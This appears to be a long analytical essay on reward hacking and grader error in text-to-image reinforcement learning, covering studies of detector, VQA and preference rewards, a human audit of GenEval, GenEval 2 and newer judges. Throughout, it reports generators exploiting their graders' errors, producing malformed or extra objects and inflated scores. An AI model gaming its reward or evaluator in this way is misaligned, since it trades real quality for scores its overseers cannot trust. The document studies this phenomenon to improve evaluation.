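In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared how different graders affect the same generator. They trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, with four rewards: Grounding DINO (a detector), HPS (a preference model), HPS combined with Grounding DINO, and a VQA-type judge fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt.

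Each reward mostly raised its own kind of score. In the smaller model, training on the detector or the VQA-type judge raised that grader's score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the prompt-matching scores, and most measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. The combined reward gave steadier but smaller gains. VQAScore, PickScore and UnifiedReward, which were not used in training, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

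Training on HPS led to garish colours. Training on the detector or the VQA-type judge led to simpler scenes built around the requested objects, where those objects are easier to recognise. Malformed objects appeared under all four rewards, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues take the falling scores as evidence of reward hacking, but graders that were not used in training gave more favorable scores. The team used WISE, a benchmark of prompts that need some general knowledge, such as "traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival". GPT-4o grades the images for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty, and the table gives the first two scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

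| Reward used in training | Small model: consistency | Small model: realism | Large model: consistency | Large model: realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Detector | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| VQA-type judge | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| HPS and detector | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o rated the small model above its original version after every kind of training, even for realism. The large model gained much less, and it lost realism when trained on the detector or on HPS alone. A weak generator may have so much room to improve that the gains from any sensible reward outweigh the damage, which becomes visible in a stronger generator because it has less to gain.

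Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to find out why malformed objects got through. In each pair, people had labelled one image clean and the other malformed. A grader gets a point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Grader | Preferred the clean image | Tied | Preferred the malformed image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
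| VQA-type judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

The detector's 58% is close to chance mostly because of ties. When it scored the two images differently, it scored the clean one higher in 46 of 59 cases, or 78%. HPS never tied, and it scored the clean image higher about half the time. In training, HPS therefore often rewards a malformed object over a sound one, whereas the detector usually gives them the same score, and a tie doesn't steer the generator toward either one. If the generator starts producing malformed objects for some other reason, training on the detector's scores will seldom correct it.

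These results also weaken the case that Flow-GRPO preserved image quality, which Liu and colleagues supported partly with DeQA and the aesthetic score. On the pairs, DeQA did no better than chance, and the aesthetic score was more often higher for the malformed image than for the clean one. DeQA reacts to blur and damaged texture, so its score of 4.01 is good evidence that the pictures were still sharp, but very weak evidence that objects such as bicycles had the right parts.

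### A reward for the absence of artefacts

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, puts one more question to a VQA model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

ArtifactReward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The method uses about 200 labelled images to improve the question put to the VQA model, without retraining the model. A language model looks at images that the VQA model misjudges with the current question, suggests what the question lacks and rewrites it. The program keeps the versions that best separate clean images from malformed ones, and repeats the process. The original question was one clumsy sentence. One optimised version tells the VQA model to look for odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

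ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, tied on 2 and was wrong on 39, for an accuracy of 80%. If those pairs overlapped with the images used to tune the question, its accuracy on new images would probably be lower. The detector's accuracy was similar, at 78% of the pairs it didn't tie, but it tied far more often than ArtifactReward.

Adding it to the detector reward raised GPT-4o's realism score from 0.41 to 0.56 for the small model and from 0.52 to 0.63 for the large one. Consistency with the prompt rose too, though only slightly for the large model. Adding it to HPS made the images more realistic but less beautiful by GPT-4o's scores, probably because the colours became less vivid.

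ArtifactReward is still a VQA model, and it got about a fifth of the pairs wrong. With longer training, an image generator could learn to exploit those errors, as happened with LLaVA's weakness for written numbers.

### Extra objects and unrequested text

By mid-2026, researchers were training stronger generators on checklists of yes-or-no questions much like DSG's. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a checklist reward on prompts from Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of generated images. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the preference model HPSv3 raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its checklist score by about 14%. Training it on the checklist raised the checklist score by 8% and did not improve the preference scores.

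Combining the two kinds of reward worked better. In a plain sum, the reward with the larger spread dominates. If preference scores vary by two points within a group and checklist scores by a tenth of a point, the checklist has little effect. The researchers therefore computed a separate advantage for each reward and added the advantages. With FLUX.1-dev, this raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone had raised the checklist score by only 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. The test used new prompts but the same graders as training, so it shows that the two rewards are compatible but can't show that the generator avoided exploiting the graders' errors.

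A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), applied the combined reward to a newer generator, FLUX.2-dev, and found that, as a side effect, the generator added unrequested objects. One prompt described children's toys appearing only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained generator drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Extra objects can make the requested things easier to recognise, and they lose no points on a checklist that covers only whether things are present.

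Ban and colleagues added questions about what should not be in the picture. Asking these questions for every prompt led the generator to remove harmless background, so the researchers used them only for prompts that call for strict obedience. With this restriction, Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator's images to the original generator's 64.2% of the time, compared with 60.5% when the extra questions applied to every prompt and 58.9% without them.

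Even the best of these versions had faults. An audit of 205 failures found garbled writing that the prompt had not asked for, such as nonsense on a napkin, and a drift towards photographs, including for a prompt that requested a storybook illustrator's style. Ban and colleagues treat both as exploits of the preference reward. They used a VQA model to check for each fault and cancelled any positive preference reward for images where it found one.

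Cancelling an image's reward when it had the faults worked better than giving points for avoiding them, with a win rate of 63.5% compared with 52.6%. A generator can exploit points for avoiding faults like any other score, but the cancellation rule never adds to an image's reward. The win rate before either remedy was 64.2%, so the cancellation rule alone did not raise it. The overall improvement came from averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the rule, which brought the win rate to 66.0%.

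People also preferred the trained generators, so training on graders' scores can introduce flaws and still improve a generator overall. In blind votes on Arena, FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with the first version and to 1,202 with the averaged one.

### Whether rule-based rewards resist exploitation

Supporters of detector rewards argue that a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a score from a VQA or preference model. Calling the rewards "verifiable" goes further and implies that they can't be wrong. That is nearly true in arithmetic, where a program compares an answer with the known one, but an image reward applies its exact rule to boxes that a detector has guessed. Scores based on similar guesses had already ranked the generator CPGAN above real photographs by 2021.

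The newer evidence against detector rewards is milder, since none of these experiments found a detector reward producing anything as blatant as the misspelt turtles. The extra objects and garbled text appeared in training runs without a detector reward, so they are not direct evidence against it. When Grounding DINO scored a sound object and a malformed one differently, it usually gave the sound one the higher score. Flow-GRPO's gains on other prompts and other graders are also hard to explain if the generator had mainly learned to exploit one detector's errors.

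A detector reward does not protect anything outside its rule. GenEval's score was the same whether or not image quality declined, and Grounding DINO scored most malformed objects the same as well-formed ones. Liu and colleagues used the same reward in both of their GenEval runs and changed only the penalty, so the low level of visible damage was due to the penalty, not the rule.

The penalty keeps the generator close to the original, whether a change would produce more correct images or more false accepts. If a small change in style were enough to make the detector pass more wrong images, the penalty would allow it. A grader not used in training could help detect this, provided it didn't miss the same errors as the detector.

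## December 2025: a human audit finds GenEval up to 17.7 points off

In 2025 many developers still reported GenEval gains of two or three points over earlier generators, and some trained their models on its detector. GenEval's human study, from 2023, covered only Stable Diffusion 2.1, IF-XL and pictures retrieved from the web. Kamath and colleagues therefore compared GenEval's scores with human judgments again, using eight generators released from 2022 to 2025.

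Each generator produced one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. Six generators had been trained to work with rewritten prompts, so they also produced a second set of images from longer versions of the prompts. For example, "a photo of two backpacks" became a paragraph about a black backpack and a navy one side by side on a wooden floor. GenEval still compared the second set with the original short prompts.

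Three annotators judged every image in the 14 sets, giving 23,226 annotations, and they were unanimous on 85.1% of the images. They were asked whether the image matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed. Only the first answer counted towards the score. The second question was included to stop annotators from failing a matching image because it was badly drawn. In the instructions, a picture of two dogs counts as a match for "two dogs" even though one of them has two faces.

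### Scores from the grader and from people

These are the scores for the original, short prompts.

| Generator | Released | GenEval | People | Error in GenEval's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 44.8% | 42.5% | +2.4 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 53.5% | 56.6% | −3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2024 | 69.8% | 75.2% | −5.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 2024 | 62.9% | 73.1% | −10.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 69.6% | 77.0% | −7.4 |
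| Bagel | 2025 | 78.8% | 87.7% | −8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 81.4% | 92.4% | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 75.4% | 93.1% | −17.7 |

(Some errors differ by a tenth of a point from the difference between the scores because of rounding.)

People ranked Gemini first, but GenEval ranked it third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. Gemini's lead over Qwen-Image in the human scores is only 0.7 points, well within chance for 553 images each, so those two are best treated as tied. The reversal with Bagel is more serious, because people scored Gemini 5.4 points higher than Bagel and GenEval scored it 3.4 points lower. A developer choosing between Gemini and Bagel on GenEval's scores would have picked Bagel, which followed these prompts less often.

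An error of 17.7 points is also several times larger than the gains developers were reporting. If two generators differ by three points on GenEval, the grader's errors on their images can easily differ by more than that.

### A benchmark near its ceiling

The scores for rewritten prompts are closer to the way developers run recent generators.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Error in GenEval's score |
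|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 79.2% | 85.9% | −6.7 |
| Flux.1-dev | 79.6% | 95.3% | −15.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 82.5% | 92.8% | −10.3 |
| Bagel | 86.1% | 95.1% | −9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 87.2% | 94.8% | −7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 82.1% | 96.7% | −14.6 |

People scored Flux, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini within 1.9 points of one another, all near the maximum. GenEval's scores for the same four models spanned 7.6 points, so most of that spread came from its errors. GenEval also scored Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large slightly higher than Gemini, although people scored it 3.9 points lower.

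Kamath and colleagues conclude that GenEval is saturated: the best generators now get nearly every prompt right, so the benchmark can no longer separate them. On this evidence, Flux had nearly solved the benchmark when it came out in August 2024, more than a year before the audit. Nobody could tell from its GenEval score of 79.6%, which appeared to leave plenty of room for improvement.

However, Flux reached 95.3% only with the rewritten prompts. With the short ones, people passed 73.1% of its images. The rewriter adds details about where things stand and what they look like, so the 95.3% measures the rewriter and the generator together.

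*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on the generator of that name, describes a similar mismatch among newer generators. Of the six it compares, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 ranked first in user votes but in the middle on GenEval. One configuration of Boogu's generator scored 92% on GenEval, while the version its developers considered stronger and released scored 85%. The report attributes the mismatch to saturation, unrealistic prompts and benchmark prompts leaking into training data. The comparison is weaker evidence against the grader than the audit is, because users also vote on beauty and detail, not only on whether an image matches its prompt.

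### Dining tables and toothbrushes

Kamath and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the photographs used to train GenEval's detector. In the COCO dataset, a dining table is usually seen from above, with chairs or people around it. For the prompt "a dining table", Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew a table that the detector recognised with a confidence of 0.91. Bagel also drew a dining table, but the detector labelled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86, so GenEval marked the image as a failure.

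Their other example is the prompt "toothbrush above a bus". In COCO, toothbrushes tend to appear in bathrooms or in people's hands, and birds in the sky. Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush in the air above a bus, but the detector labelled it a bird. GenEval reported no toothbrush in this image or in Stable Diffusion 2.1's, and failed both for that reason.

The explanation is plausible, and it fits the trouble with clip art that Ghosh and colleagues reported when they released GenEval. But two images cannot show how common the problem is. Both come from Bagel, which had the smallest error of the four leading generators on the short prompts, and the paper gives no comparable example from Gemini, which had the largest.

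Some of the gap probably comes from GenEval's rules. The annotators could accept one object as "above" another if it was higher either in the image or in the scene it depicts. For example, they were told to accept an overhead view of a couch and a cup for "a couch below a cup". GenEval only compares the positions of the objects' bounding boxes in the image, so it can fail such an image even when it detects both objects perfectly. The audit doesn't break the errors down by task, which would have helped to separate detection errors from errors caused by the rules.

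### Whether the grader has drifted

Kamath and colleagues call the growing error "benchmark drift". They argue that generated images have changed so much since 2022 that a fixed grader no longer judges them well. The scores do show a growing error, but a grader with constant error rates would also fall further below people's scores as generators improve.

The following calculation, which is not in their paper, tests how much of the growth this could explain. It uses the earlier formula for a reported score and assumes that the false-reject rate m and the false-accept rate a are the same for every generator. Between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini, the human score p rises by 50.6 points and GenEval's score r by 30.6, so 1 − m − a = 30.6 / 50.6 = 0.605. Putting Stable Diffusion 2.1's scores back into the formula gives a false-accept rate of about 19% and a false-reject rate of about 20%.

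With those rates, the grader is right on about 80% of images from either generator, but its score is 2 points too high for the first and 18 points too low for the second. A grader with the same error rates throughout could therefore produce the whole trend from the first generator to the second.

The other six generators can be used to test the calculation, because it did not use their scores. For each generator, the last column gives the false-reject rate that would produce its actual score if the false-accept rate stayed at 19%.

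| Generator | Predicted error | Actual error | False-reject rate that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | used in the fit | +2.4 | 20% |
| SDXL | −3.3 | −3.1 | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | −10.6 | −5.4 | 13% |
| Flux.1-dev | −9.8 | −10.1 | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | −11.3 | −7.4 | 15% |
| Bagel | −15.6 | −8.9 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | −17.4 | −11.0 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | used in the fit | −17.7 | 20% |

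The prediction is very close for SDXL and Flux. For the other four it is 4 to 7 points too large, while chance typically moves an error measured on 553 images by only about two points. Fixed grader error rates therefore explain why the errors generally grow, but the rates must also depend on the generator to explain why the error is so much smaller for Qwen-Image than for Gemini when people scored the two almost equally.

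The false-reject rates in the last column don't clearly depend on the generator's age. They are about as high for the two oldest generators as for Gemini, and lower for Bagel and Qwen-Image, which came out the same year as Gemini. If the only problem were that images had moved away from COCO over time, Bagel and Qwen-Image should have higher rates than SDXL.

This result depends on the assumed false-accept rate. If that rate were 10% for every generator, the false-reject rate would be 8% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 20% for Gemini, a real decline in the grader's performance. Bagel and Qwen-Image would have false-reject rates of 12% and 13%, so the generator would still matter.

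The two error rates for each generator would answer the question. Kamath and colleagues have a human verdict for every image, so they could calculate both rates, but the paper and its appendices give only the total scores.

The rewritten prompts offer a partial answer, because so few of those images are wrong that the false-accept rate hardly matters. People passed 96.7% of Gemini's images and GenEval passed 82.1%, so GenEval must have rejected at least 15% of the right ones, even if it passed no wrong ones. For Qwen-Image, the false-reject rate was at most 13.5%, even if GenEval passed every wrong image. The gap between these limits is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the limits assume that GenEval passed none of Gemini's wrong images and all of Qwen-Image's. If the false-accept rate was 19% for both, the false-reject rate would be about 16% for Gemini and 9% for Qwen-Image.

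The 2023 study gives another reason to doubt that the grader has become much worse. Ghosh and colleagues found that GenEval's scores were already 7 points below people's for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 11 points below for IF-XL. Averaged over the study's three image sources, people passed 57% of images and GenEval passed 49%, and they disagreed on about 17%. These figures imply a false-reject rate near 22% and a false-accept rate near 10%. Both rates are rough because people judged images from only 100 prompts per source, while GenEval's scores cover all 553, but the false-reject rate is about as high as any estimate for Gemini.

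The two studies also differ on where the trend starts. GenEval's score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 7 points too low in 2023 and 2.4 points too high in the later audit. Both studies used the same grader, but the images were different, and the audit asked for a single verdict instead of separate answers about number, colour and position. This difference of about 9 points is almost half of the 20-point change the audit found between its oldest and newest generators.

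Kamath and colleagues cite GenEval's 83% agreement with people in 2023 as evidence that it was well aligned with them at its release. But at 83% agreement, the score could already be off by 17 points if all the disagreements were false rejects. GenEval's 17.7-point error on Gemini means that it agreed with people on at most 82.3% of Gemini's images, barely below the 2023 figure.

The audit therefore shows that GenEval's scores are badly wrong for some recent generators, but not that the grader has become much worse at judging individual images. The difference hardly matters to someone reading a leaderboard, but it does matter for repairing the benchmark. A newer detector would help with unfamiliar-looking images, yet any grader that rejects a fifth of correct images will score a good generator far too low.

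### Re-grading the images that GenEval rejected

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) provide a second check in *EPIC*. Their method draws an image, checks each requirement in the prompt with SAM 3 and other vision models, and edits or redraws the image if a check fails. Its images scored 90.0% on GenEval. Mun and colleagues then had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, review the 227 images that GenEval had rejected, and it judged 190 of them (83.7%) correct.

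The paper doesn't give the total number of images, but its scores for each task match four images for each of the 553 prompts, or 2,212. If that total is right, the 227 are all of GenEval's rejections.

| Task | Images | Rejected by GenEval | Judged right by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 320 | 3 | 3 |
| Two objects | 396 | 16 | 16 |
| Counting | 320 | 41 | 35 |
| Colours | 376 | 41 | 29 |
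| Position | 400 | 36 | 32 |
| Attribute binding | 400 | 90 | 75 |
| All | 2,212 | 227 | 190 |

In the published examples, the detector also missed a toothbrush below a pizza, a blue carrot and an ordinary backpack. In other examples, the detector found the object but the colour check misclassified it, labelling a green tennis racket and a white baseball glove as brown and a red apple as pink.

Mun and colleagues warn against reading 83.7% as GenEval's false-reject rate, because it is a share of the rejected images rather than of the correct ones. If GPT-5.5's verdicts are right and all 1,985 images that passed were correct, the false-reject rate is 190 out of 2,175, or 8.7%. GPT-5.5 did not grade the images that passed, and the rate would be higher if some of them were wrong.

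Nobody labelled the 227 images by hand, so the check relies on GPT-5.5, which may have overlooked real faults. Khan and colleagues had found that its predecessor, GPT-5.4, and similar models sometimes failed to penalise more than half of subtle faults. If GPT-5.5 passed every correct image and half of the wrong ones, 153 of the 227 images, or about two thirds, would still be correct.

A VQA model can also be too strict. Elfatairy and colleagues compared VQA judges with their own newer detector chain on 600 human-labeled images. Every VQA judge they tested rejected more of the images that people had accepted than the detector chain did. Some of the 37 rejections that GPT-5.5 upheld may therefore also have been mistakes.

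The human audit makes the result easier to believe. For Gemini with rewritten prompts, GenEval rejected 17.9% of the images and people rejected 3.3%. Even if GenEval rejected every image that people did, 82% of its rejections were wrong. This is close to GPT-5.5's figure, though the images came from a different generator.

The result is consistent with drift, as Mun and colleagues say, but they re-graded images from one system at one time, so it can't show whether the detector did any better on older images. It is stronger evidence that when GenEval fails an image from a very good generator, the grader is usually wrong.

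### Consequences for generators trained on the detector

The audit also helps estimate how much of the 95% GenEval score that Liu and colleagues reached with Flow-GRPO came from images whose objects are easier to detect.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the closest model in the audit is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On the short prompts, people passed 77.0% of the Large model's images and GenEval passed 69.6%, so GenEval rejected at least 9.6% of the correct images. At that rate a perfect generator would score only 90.4%, so about 5 points of the 95% or more would have come from objects being easier to detect. At the 15% false-reject rate in the table above, about 10 points would have come from easier detection.

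This is an inference, because the audit did not include the Medium version or any generator known to be trained on the detector. The 5 or 10 points do not necessarily come from fooling the detector, since an object that a detector finds easily may also be clearer to a person. But readers take a higher GenEval score to mean that more images follow their prompts, and these points do not reflect such an increase.

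Rewriting the prompts can make detection easier without any such training. The published examples specify a photographic style, and one specifies two objects "positioned without overlap". If the error rates fitted earlier stayed fixed, each extra point in the human score should add about 0.6 points to GenEval's. Rewriting raised Gemini's human score by 3.6 points, which should have raised its GenEval score by about 2, but that score rose by 6.7. For all six generators that used rewriting, GenEval's score rose about 3 to 4.5 points more than fixed error rates would predict.

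Choosing among finished images may have the same effect. Mun and colleagues also generated 32 images per prompt with FLUX.2-Klein-9B, the generator that EPIC uses, and had a vision-language model called NVILA pick the best. The GenEval score rose from 85.0% for single images to 96.4%. Many of the picked images were surely better, but the detector can have rejected only a few correct ones, since just 3.6% of the picked images failed. If at least 90% of the picked images were correct, the detector wrongly rejected at most 4% of the correct ones, well below the rates for the generators in the audit. NVILA probably favoured images in which the requested objects were easy to see.

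However, some evidence suggests that most of the gain from training is real. *MaskSense* (2026) trains the image generator Meissonic with reinforcement learning, using GenEval as one of the rewards. It then grades images for GenEval's prompts with Qwen-VL-Plus, a VQA model that was not used in the training. Meissonic scored 70.1% before this training, 86.2% after a standard form of it, and 91.9% after the paper's own method.

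These gains of 16 and 22 points could still be somewhat inflated, because a VQA model may also recognise plain, well-separated objects more easily. Flow-GRPO's 95% therefore most likely reflects a large real improvement plus several points gained because the objects are easier to detect.

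## 2025 and 2026: newer judges, second judges and human calibration

Researchers had begun to replace GenEval's detector before the December 2025 audit measured how far off its scores were. *Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pointed to false rejects, which are correct images that the detector failed. A correct image of a green hot dog could fail because the detector only weakly associates hot dogs with green. The detector could also miscount objects when they overlapped.

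The GenEval++ benchmark uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its grader, or judge. It has 280 prompts, 40 for each of seven combinations of attributes. GPT-4.1 checks each image against a list of objects, counts, colours, positions and sizes, and passes it only if every item is right. The prompts are harder than those in GenEval, on which many generators already scored between 80% and 90%.

The score measures style as well as accuracy. An image in anime style fails because the prompts ask for a photo. Ye and colleagues also used the benchmark to test Echo-4o, a generator they had trained on about 180,000 pictures made by GPT-4o. About 68,000 of those pictures came from prompts that combine several objects and attributes, much like the benchmark's prompts. GPT-4o and the judge, GPT-4.1, come from the same company, so a judge from another developer would have made the test more independent.

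### GenEval 2 and its two averages

Kamath and colleagues followed their audit with a new benchmark, GenEval 2. Its 800 prompts are built from templates, with 100 at each length from 3 to 10 elements. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven elements: two counts, two objects, a colour, a material and a relation. Half of the 40 object types are not in COCO, counts range from two to seven, and the relations include three verbs (chasing, playing with, jumping over).

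Image generators still have room to improve on the benchmark. People checked every element in 400 images from each of eight generators. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got everything right in 58% of images for three-element prompts, but in only 4% for ten-element prompts. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the best overall result. It got 85.3% of individual elements right, but everything right in only 35.8% of images.

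Soft-TIFA, the grader, asks a VQA model one question per element. The templates that produce the prompts also produce the questions, so no element goes unchecked, as could happen when a language model wrote the questions for TIFA. The grader then averages the probabilities P₁ to P_N that the VQA model gives to the N correct answers, in one of two ways:

arithmetic mean = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

geometric mean = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

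Suppose the prompt is "two metal toys", and one image shows two metal toys while another shows three. The probabilities here are invented.

| | Two toys drawn | Three toys drawn |
|---|---|---|
| How many toys? P("two") | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Are they metal? P("yes") | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Are there any toys? P("yes") | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of elements that are correct, which is two thirds for the second image. One bad answer lowers the geometric mean much more, so Kamath and colleagues use it to estimate whether the image matches the whole prompt.

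With Qwen3-VL-8B as the VQA model, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached an AUROC of 94.5% against human verdicts on whole prompts. Its arithmetic mean reached 93.0%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. Out of 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong image, the geometric mean would score the wrong image higher in about 55 and VQAScore in about 76.

### Why the scores are still too high

Soft-TIFA ranks images well but scores them too high, giving Gemini 44.6% where people judged 31.0% of its images fully right.

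Part of the reason is the geometric mean. Because it takes the Nth root, a single mistake lowers the score less as the prompt gets longer. If the VQA model gives 0.02 to the one wrong element of a ten-element image and 0.97 to the other nine, the image scores 0.66, although a person would fail it. The image keeps some credit even when the model is nearly certain that an element is wrong. In one published example, Qwen3-VL gave "four" a probability of 0.00000008 for an image with the wrong number of bicycles. If one of ten answers had that probability and the rest had 0.99, the score would still be 0.19.

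Generators whose wrong images are near misses therefore gain the most. If Gemini's right images averaged 1 and its wrong ones 0.2, its score would be 44.8%, almost exactly its actual Soft-TIFA score. Stable Diffusion 2.1 gets only a third of elements right, so its wrong images usually contain several errors and score close to zero, and its total is less than 3 points too high. Near misses can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-Image gets nearly as many elements right as Gemini (82.0% against 84.4%), yet its score is 7 points too high, while Gemini's is nearly 14 points too high.

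Multiplying the probabilities without taking the root would remove the credit for near misses, but it would also lower the scores of images that correctly match long prompts. For example, ten correct answers at 0.97 multiply to 0.74. The arithmetic mean is easier to take at face value because, for the six newest generators, it is within 2 points of the share of elements that people judged right.

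Verbs are an exception, because Soft-TIFA scores them too low rather than too high. For the four leading generators, people accepted 65.0% of the verb relations, while Soft-TIFA's average was 31.4%. Even if the VQA model gave every wrong verb a probability of zero, its average for the right ones would be only 0.48. Few questions test verbs, so this barely affects the total score, but a developer who relied on the breakdown by skill would try to fix a weakness in the generator that is mostly an error in the grader.

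### Judges older than the generators

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether a VQA judge, like a detector, can go out of date. They ran VQAScore and Soft-TIFA with three generations of one model family as the judge: Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). VQAScore's AUROC was high for generators older than the judge and fell for newer ones, while Soft-TIFA's fell less.

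| AUROC, all generators | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 87.0% | 88.1% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 93.0% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 90.6% |

The proposed explanation is that a judge's answer to a narrow question, such as how many cows there are, is less affected by changes in the overall look of images than its answer to a question about the whole prompt. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the newest generator in the study, came out a month before Qwen3-VL, so only the two older judges were tested on generators newer than themselves. The figures for the oldest generators are also uncertain, because people judged only about 10 of the 400 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 fully correct. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes, which would lower any judge's AUROC. Kamath and colleagues accept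 that Soft-TIFA might drift too, given more time.

The table also allows a comparison of open and closed judges. Kamath and colleagues argue against using GPT-4o because OpenAI keeps changing it and may withdraw it, and because outsiders can't tell exactly what its reported probabilities represent. On their images, Qwen3-VL, an open model, also did better than GPT-4o with both methods. But GPT-4o was an old model by then, and a newer closed model might have beaten Qwen3-VL.

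A fixed open judge is the better choice for a leaderboard. Its errors are repeatable, so people can measure them, whereas an unannounced update to a closed judge can change the false-reject and false-accept rates between entries. A stronger closed judge suits a one-off comparison in which the same version grades every image. Whichever kind a benchmark uses, its maintainers should keep the images so that a better judge can regrade them all.

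### A judge trained for the task

In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to grade images. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote questions about images from 36 generators and scored each answer from 1 to 5. DynEval-4B, which started as Qwen3-VL-4B, learned from 250,000 of these examples to write and answer such questions itself. The training used no human ratings. DynEval-4B's overall score for an image gives equal weight to how well it matches the prompt and to its quality.

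Marjit and colleagues then compared graders on images that people had rated. The table gives Spearman's correlation for five of the seven collections.

| Rated images | VQAScore | GenEval 2's grader | DynEval-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GenAI-Bench | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| EvalMi | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GenEval | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| RichHF | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

DynEval-4B did well for a model half the size of the one in GenEval 2's grader. On GenEval's images, all three beat the original detector chain, which scored 0.48. The comparison also suggests that Soft-TIFA's lead over VQAScore depends on the prompts. VQAScore was ahead on GenAI-Bench, whose prompts involve comparison and negation and don't come from templates, though the two methods may have used different VQA models.

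These are again correlations across many prompts, so they don't show whether DynEval-4B's scores are too high or too low overall. Marjit and colleagues also list a correlation of 0.75 on GenEval 2, but they describe that benchmark as lacking human annotations, so it is unclear what they compared the scores with.

Learning from another model makes large training sets cheap to build, but it also passes on that model's errors. If Qwen3-VL-235B regularly misjudged verbs, DynEval-4B would learn to misjudge them too, and more examples would only reinforce the error. The small model also matches the larger one less closely on images with many objects. The overlap between their image-quality questions was 0.89 (where 1 is complete overlap) for images with up to five objects, and 0.70 for those with 16 to 20.

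### Training generators on GenEval 2

Six months after GenEval 2 appeared, researchers were training generators on it. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the official templates to make 20,000 training prompts and tested on the 800 official prompts. Its method calculates exactly how far each update has moved the generator from its previous version. Once that distance exceeds a limit, the method blocks any update that would increase it. Earlier methods, including Flow-GRPO, limit the change using a noisy estimate.

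The next table shows results for FLUX.2-klein-base-9B. GRPO-Guard is an earlier training method, CPS is Wang and Yu's way of generating the training images, and PickScore and HPSv2 are models that predict human preferences.

| Training | GenEval 2 | PickScore, other prompts | HPSv2, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 20.05 | 0.230 |
| GRPO-Guard, GenEval 2 only | 82.8% | 18.45 | 0.167 |
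| Flow-DPPO with CPS, GenEval 2 only | 92.6% | 20.79 | 0.272 |
| Flow-DPPO, four rewards | 57.7% | 22.90 | 0.368 |

The GenEval 2 figures are Soft-TIFA's geometric mean, the stricter of the two averages. They use the same scale as Gemini's 44.6%, the best score in Kamath and colleagues' study, so the trained generator's 92.6% is more than twice as high. But GenEval 2 provided both the training reward and the final score, so the 92.6% may reflect practice on its templates and exploiting the grader's errors as well as better images.

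PickScore and HPSv2 were not used as training rewards in the first three rows. Their scores there show that GRPO-Guard damaged the generator on ordinary prompts and that Flow-DPPO with CPS did not, which is useful evidence for the method. They don't help check whether a picture has seven flamingos, because they were built to predict preferences. In the last row, both were among the rewards, together with CLIP, so their rise has the same weakness as the GenEval 2 score.

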